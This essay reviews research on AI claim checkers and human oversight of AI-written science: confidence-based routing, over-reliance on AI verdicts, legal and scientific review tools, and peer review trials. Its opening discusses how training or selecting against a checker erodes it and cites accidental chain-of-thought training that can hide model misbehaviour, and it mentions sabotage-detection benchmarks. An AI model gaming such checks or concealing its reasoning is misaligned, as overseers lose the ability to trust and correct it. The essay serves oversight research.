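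Each use of a hidden check also reveals something about it. A developer who discards every model that fails the audit and trains new ones until one passes is still selecting for models that pass the audit. Withholding checks also denies honest authors useful criticism. Many authors who tried Google's Paper Assistant Tool fixed real errors before submission, but reviewers who then ran the same tool would learn little from a clean report.

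An overseer can recover some of the lost information by asking how many drafts the author submitted to the checker. A sound argument that passes 90% of the time would almost never need 20 attempts. AI research systems that automatically log their work could supply this count, if the author cannot edit the log.

Developers can use a checker to audit a model without rewarding the model for passing. This keeps the checker useful as a warning, but gives up the training signal that many scalable oversight methods, including debate, aim to supply. It also doesn't prevent other kinds of selection, since authors can still choose the drafts that pass.

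The rule is also easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents in which Anthropic's training put pressure on models' written reasoning. Redwood Research warns that such accidents can make misbehaviour look unintentional or hide it altogether, and that later models may partly inherit this tendency if developers use the affected models to start their training. A developer who wants to keep a claim checker out of training therefore also has to look for indirect routes, such as training data limited to papers the checker approved.

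## Whether people decide better with a claim checker

A person who always follows a claim checker is exactly as accurate as the checker. To do better, they have to overrule its mistakes while accepting its correct verdicts. This gets harder as checkers improve, because a better checker leaves fewer mistakes to catch and gives people more reason to trust it.

Earlier experiments are not encouraging. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which found that people find it harder to add anything when AI alone outperforms them. It also describes a test of CriticGPT, an AI system that looks for bugs in code. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

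### Sending doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried giving people only the sentences that an AI checker was unsure about. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

The checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for the task. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the final one, with this confidence:

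confidence = runs with the most common verdict / all valid runs

If 20 of 33 runs judged a sentence accurate, for example, the verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 61%.

The people were 475 paid crowd workers recruited through the website Prolific. They could search the web but had no special skill in fact-checking. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. The majority answer for each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, although the paper's appendix gives 84.7%. The AI checker was right 87.7% of the time.

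But the checker did much worse when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide these sentences therefore improved the overall result:

gain = share of sentences sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, so raising accuracy on them from 60.5% to 71.3% raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. A later group of crowd workers saw the AI's search results and selected quotations before they answered. Their majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which makes the overall gain about 3.5 points. Jain and colleagues report the resulting accuracy as 91.3%.

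The table gives approximate numbers of correct verdicts, calculated from these percentages.

| | 1,638 sentences the AI kept | 280 sentences it was unsure about | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,513 | 169 | 1,682 |
| AI, with unaided people deciding the 280 | 1,513 | 200 | 1,713 |
| AI, with people who saw the evidence deciding the 280 | 1,513 | 237 | 1,750 |

Both combinations were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, so they showed complementarity. The gain may be slightly overstated because the researchers used the same sentences to choose the 62% threshold and to measure the result.

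Routing by confidence also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected, because people see only the sentences it is unsure about. In the best combination, about 168 verdicts were still wrong, and about 125 of these, or three-quarters, were on sentences that never reached a person. If authors select arguments because they pass the checker, the checker's mistakes on those arguments will be of this kind.

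### What to show the person

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the display matters. They compared ten conditions, one with no help and nine with different parts of the AI's output. An average of 72 people took part in each, and nobody was in more than one. The parts were:

- **Search results:** the AI's queries and the pages it found.
- **Evidence:** quotations that the AI had selected, copied word for word from those pages.
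- **Reasoning:** a list of the claims in the sentence, with an explanation of whether the evidence supported each one.
- **Verdicts:** the AI's judgement of each claim and of the whole sentence.
- **Confidence:** a percentage and a label of low, medium or high.

The table shows how often individual people were right about the 280 doubtful sentences.

| Display | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
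|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. It shows how much people can over-rely on the AI. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did far worse than people with no help. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and the small overall improvement could have been due to chance.

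The only display that clearly raised overall accuracy showed just the search results and evidence. It helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This may be because the AI can find useful quotations even when it draws the wrong conclusion from them, and people shown only the quotations can use them without seeing that conclusion.

The effects of the other displays fell in between. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone lowered people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the drop could be due to chance. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference, and the same was true of a short debate with one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and that the debate display had twice as much text as the next longest display, so people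 may have ignored it.

Participants over-relied on the AI's output even though they had read several times that it could be misleading. In a follow-up, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. People also took longer per sentence with every kind of help than without it, and longest with search results alone.

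*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people who checked AI-generated answers against a document using the full PDF, passages picked out by a search tool, or an explanation written by a language model. The passages and explanations both made checking faster than the PDF alone, but the explanations made people rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. The paper suggests that sending people to the full document may produce more accurate judgements for complex checks.

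A developer could therefore show quotations first and hold back the verdict until the person has answered. Jain and colleagues cite earlier findings that people over-rely on AI less when they have to make an initial decision before seeing its advice. After seeing the verdict, the person could look again at the claims where they and the checker disagree.

### When people get better at the task

The benefit of showing evidence disappeared when Jain and colleagues ran a third wave of experiments. They recruited from the same pool of crowd workers, many of whom had by then practised on this task or similar ones. Without help, individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 doubtful sentences they scored 74.1%, slightly more than the less practised group had scored with the evidence.

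Seeing the evidence no longer made a clear difference to these people. Seeing the full display, including the verdicts and confidence scores, reduced their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. When the majority verdict of unaided people on those sentences was combined with the AI's verdicts on the others, overall accuracy was 90.3%. It was 90.5% when people saw the evidence and 88.9% when they saw the full display.

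Practice could also account for half or more of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 91.3% came from people who could have taken part in previous experiments, while the 89.3% came from people new to the study. The third wave reached 90.3% without AI help, even with fewer answers per sentence.

Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" for this reason. It will also change as AI models improve. Their checker used a 2024 model, and a current one would probably be right more often, so people could improve the result on fewer sentences.

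### Testing the idea on other tasks

A follow-up project that Jain also led found almost no benefit from combining people and AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception detection. More than 420 crowd workers and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered the questions.

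The researchers dropped one source of questions because the AI answered 98.3% of them correctly. They used some of the remaining questions to set rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, and tested those rules on the other 952. The AI alone was right on 68.9%, the human majority on 49.9% and the best combination on 69.3%. The combination's gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

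One reason is that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would therefore have raised accuracy to only about 78%.

The rules also missed most of those questions, because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Most of the rules therefore kept the AI's answer almost every time.

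Low AI confidence also failed to identify questions on which people did better than the AI. On the questions where the AI was least sure, people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. In the earlier study, people had been more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 60.5% for the AI. Under the formula for the gain, if people are less accurate than the AI on the questions they receive, the gain is negative, and sending them all of those questions makes the result worse.

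Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on these least certain questions. The first showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own. But accuracy rose 17.4 points when the AI was right and only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People had mostly learned to agree with the AI's correct answers. They also tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

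### Where splitting the task helped

In the second kind of help, GPT-5-mini divided each question into an average of nearly nine subquestions, as a claim checker divides a text into claims. It answered each subquestion and rated its confidence in the answer. People answered the subquestions for which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. The AI then combined all the answers into one.

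The table shows the results for seven of the sources. The first two columns of numbers cover all the test questions, and the last covers only the questions on which the AI was least confident.

| Source | Task | People alone | AI alone | Change from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Answer factual questions by searching the web | 69.4% | 86.7% | +10 points |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% | +25 points |
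| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% | +18 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 44.3% | 68.2% | −42 points |
| Hidden Agenda | Detect deception | 83.3% | 81.7% | 0 |
| SHADE-Arena | Detect deception | 42.2% | 57.8% | 0 |
| Web of Lies | Detect deception | 73.3% | 81.7% | 0 |

Splitting helped when the parts were independent. For instance, someone looking for a fact in a long text can answer several small questions about different passages. The individual figures are rough because the experiment covered only the roughly 10% of each source on which the AI was least confident, which was about 15 questions for GPQA Diamond.

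On the deception tasks, splitting failed because the AI's subquestions didn't cover the deception. When a chatbot with a hidden purpose gave gardening advice, GPT-5-mini wrote subquestions about the gardening but none about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously, so people never got to judge that. A claim checker could fail in the same way if it verified every claim in a paper but didn't check whether the authors had left out experiments that contradicted those claims.

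This is a serious loss because people did best, relative to the AI, on deception. On Hidden Agenda, they slightly outscored the AI, noticing attempts at social manipulation while the AI detected technical threats. On SHADE-Arena, they spotted warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI detected sabotage hidden in routine operations. A system that used question type, instead of the AI's confidence, to choose which questions to send to people might make better use of these differences, but Xu and colleagues have not yet tested one.

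### Reviewers who could check the quotations

A study of court work had better results, even though the AI showed its verdicts and reasoning. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines lawsuits over unpaid debts. If the person being sued never responds, the court can rule for the company that filed the case, but court staff must first check that the company's documents meet a list of legal requirements. In Los Angeles, they have about four minutes per case, and the average file is 55 pages long.

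The researchers built an assistant that first finds relevant quotations in the file. It uses software to confirm that each quotation appears there and discards any that do not. It then gives a verdict on whether the file meets the requirement, with an explanation that cites the remaining quotations. A reviewer can open the original page with the cited passage highlighted.

In the experiment, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers assigned them at random to work with or without the assistant. The table shows how often each group, and the assistant alone, judged a requirement correctly.

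| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

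On average, the assistant raised students' accuracy by 5.3 points and cut the time per requirement by 26%. Students with the assistant also scored higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. These differences were only one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues did not find them statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that students and the assistant do better together than either does alone.

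Students still over-relied on the assistant at times. For most requirements, they followed it in a few cases where it was wrong and unaided students had judged correctly. But students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes.

Several differences could explain why verdicts and reasoning did less harm here than in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. The law students had more training than the crowd workers. Their assistant was right about 93% of the time, while the crowd workers saw only a subset of sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time. The students' evidence was also easier to check. A student could confirm the date of the last payment by opening one highlighted sentence, whereas a crowd worker had to judge whether a quotation from an unfamiliar website was trustworthy and relevant. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks like the students', in which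 people can confirm an answer faster than they can find it.

Summaries may help readers less than highlighted passages do. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI-written summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

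The court study is less informative about the errors that matter most to an overseer, because most of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid cases and the files contained few real defects. With the assistant, students caught about 17 of 18 requests for too much money, compared with 11 without it. But they caught only half of the six gaps in the ownership record, with or without help, and slightly fewer of the 19 problems with addresses.

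### Tools for reading scientific papers

PaperTrail is closer to the claim checker that an overseer of AI-written science would use. It splits an AI's answer and its source papers into claims and evidence, and matches them. The reader can see which claims in the answer are supported by the papers, and which relevant claims in the papers are missing from the answer.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers at NASA. Each researcher worked on two AI-written drafts about missions to Mars, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler tool that linked sentences to source passages. One draft compared four papers, and the other defended a paper against criticism. The researchers could question a chatbot about the papers and edit each draft until they were satisfied, with a suggested time of about 20 minutes.

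| Measure | Simpler tool | PaperTrail | Likely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | No |
| Share of the draft left unchanged (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Confidence in the final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | Yes |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 | No |

PaperTrail made the researchers trust the AI less, but they kept just as much of its text. With the simpler tool, researchers who trusted the AI more tended to edit less, but this relationship disappeared with PaperTrail.

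Lack of time is one explanation. More than half of participants mentioned it, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The system was also slow, and some participants found its display cluttered. People who had more time and were used to the tool might act on their doubts.

The study does not show whether PaperTrail made anyone's judgements more accurate. The second measure in the table compares the words of the original and final drafts, so correcting a false claim counts for no more than rephrasing a true one. Leaving a sound passage alone counts as reliance, although it may be the right decision. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study, mostly because they had hardly used the tools, had entered nonsense or had met long delays, although a tool in everyday use would also have users who are hurried or frustrated.

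*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further by displaying an argument graph. The system takes a set of documents and extracts claims, evidence, objections and the assumptions that connect evidence to claims. A person can edit the graph, mark a piece of evidence as doubtful or set it aside to see whether the conclusion still has support. The AI can suggest changes, but they take effect only if the person accepts them.

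One demonstration used six papers about a redesigned cancer drug. At first, 16 pieces of evidence supported the claim that the drug helps patients and four opposed it. But 12 of the 16 came from studies in mice, and the drug had failed in a clinical trial. The argument depended on the assumption that results in mice carry over to people, which none of the papers stated. GroundWork added this assumption to the graph and marked it as inferred so readers could question it.

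Vink and colleagues showed the system to four professionals, including a lawyer and an immunologist, in guided sessions of about an hour. All four recognised the kinds of reasoning in the graph from their own work. They welcomed help finding and organising material but wanted to judge the strength of the evidence themselves. The lawyer gave more weight to recent rulings and higher courts, and the immunologist gave less weight to papers that had not passed peer review. A graph that only counts supporting and opposing items leaves out these differences in weight.

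The consultant in the group raised a different concern, saying that they came to understand the documents by working through them. If a checker does this work, an overseer may save time but be less able to notice when the checker is wrong. The sessions could not test this, because nobody used GroundWork for a real task and the researchers did not measure accuracy.

Other tools are at a similar stage. For example, *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a dashboard for choosing which of 103 AI-written papers deserve human review. The paper demonstrates the dashboard with a case study but doesn't test it with users.

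### From single sentences to scientific arguments

The experiments by Jain and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a claim checker can help people, but overseeing AI-written science differs from their task in at least three ways.

Their best result relied on several people judging each sentence. Individuals who saw the evidence correctly judged 75.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences, and a majority vote raised this to 84.5%. With one person per sentence, overall accuracy would have been about 89.8% instead of 91.3%. Reviewing scientific papers takes rarer skills and far more time per judgement, so an overseer will often have only one or two opinions on a difficult claim.

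Quotations can also settle whether a factual sentence is true more easily than whether an argument holds. Before the decisive trial of the heart drugs, a display of evidence could have shown good quotations for both stated premises and made the conclusion look well supported. To be useful, it would also have needed to show the 1982 caveat that no definitive trial had tested whether the conclusion followed from those premises.

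Finally, experts know more than crowd workers, which could make them better at catching a checker's mistakes but could also leave them with less to gain from it. The practised crowd workers gained nothing from the evidence, and the NASA researchers kept the AI's text despite their doubts, so expertise alone may not prevent over-reliance.

Experts and AI seem to notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed human and AI reviews of the same papers. One credited an AI reviewer as the only reviewer to question contradictory statements about a device's protective coating. Another thought an AI reviewer had missed the point of a paper, which probably aimed to match an existing method's accuracy with less computation. This scientist saw the real weakness as the paper's failure to show that reduction clearly. If experts can adopt the first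 kind of criticism and discard the second, they could do better with AI than without it.

### Experts looking for errors with AI help

In the closest controlled test, AI help made researchers worse at catching serious errors. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, into 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, find errors in the code and propose further tests of the findings.

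Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as an assistant, and some had ChatGPT lead with little human oversight. Each event included two papers with coding errors that the organisers knew about but had not made public. The teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, compared with 91% for those with an AI assistant and 37% for those led by AI.

The human-only and AI-assisted teams performed similarly on most measures, but the human-only teams found significantly more major coding errors. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, puts the difference at 0.7 major errors per team. The AI-led teams found the fewest, 1.1 fewer per team than the human-only teams.

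The experiment does not show why the assistant was associated with fewer discoveries. The teams may have spent time on prompts that they would otherwise have spent reading code, or they may have trusted ChatGPT when it found nothing wrong. They also had little reason to work hard, since every participant could become a co-author of the study regardless of how well their team did.

The result is a poor guide to how current AI would perform. Models have improved a lot since 2024 and can now find many errors in papers without help. ChatGPT was also a general chatbot, not built to extract claims, check each one and show the evidence. But a better model would not necessarily remove the problem. If the teams found fewer errors because they assumed that whatever ChatGPT didn't flag was correct, they might make that assumption even more readily with a more accurate model.

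Larger trials have mostly measured opinion. The AAAI conference added AI-written reviews to its 2026 review process and collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), respondents found the AI reviews helpful and preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Like the surveys of authors who tried Google's Paper Assistant Tool, this survey shows that people value the criticism, but not whether the AI reviews led the conference to accept better papers.

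In a direct test, researchers would give experts a mix of sound and flawed papers and randomly assign each expert to work alone, with the evidence and doubtful assumptions a checker identifies, or with those and the checker's verdicts. They would compare all three groups with the checker alone. The papers would need to include enough flaws that the checker misses, because otherwise people could do well just by agreeing with it. For each group, the researchers would count the flawed papers accepted, the sound papers rejected and the hours spent. They would report results separately for the papers the checker got wrong.
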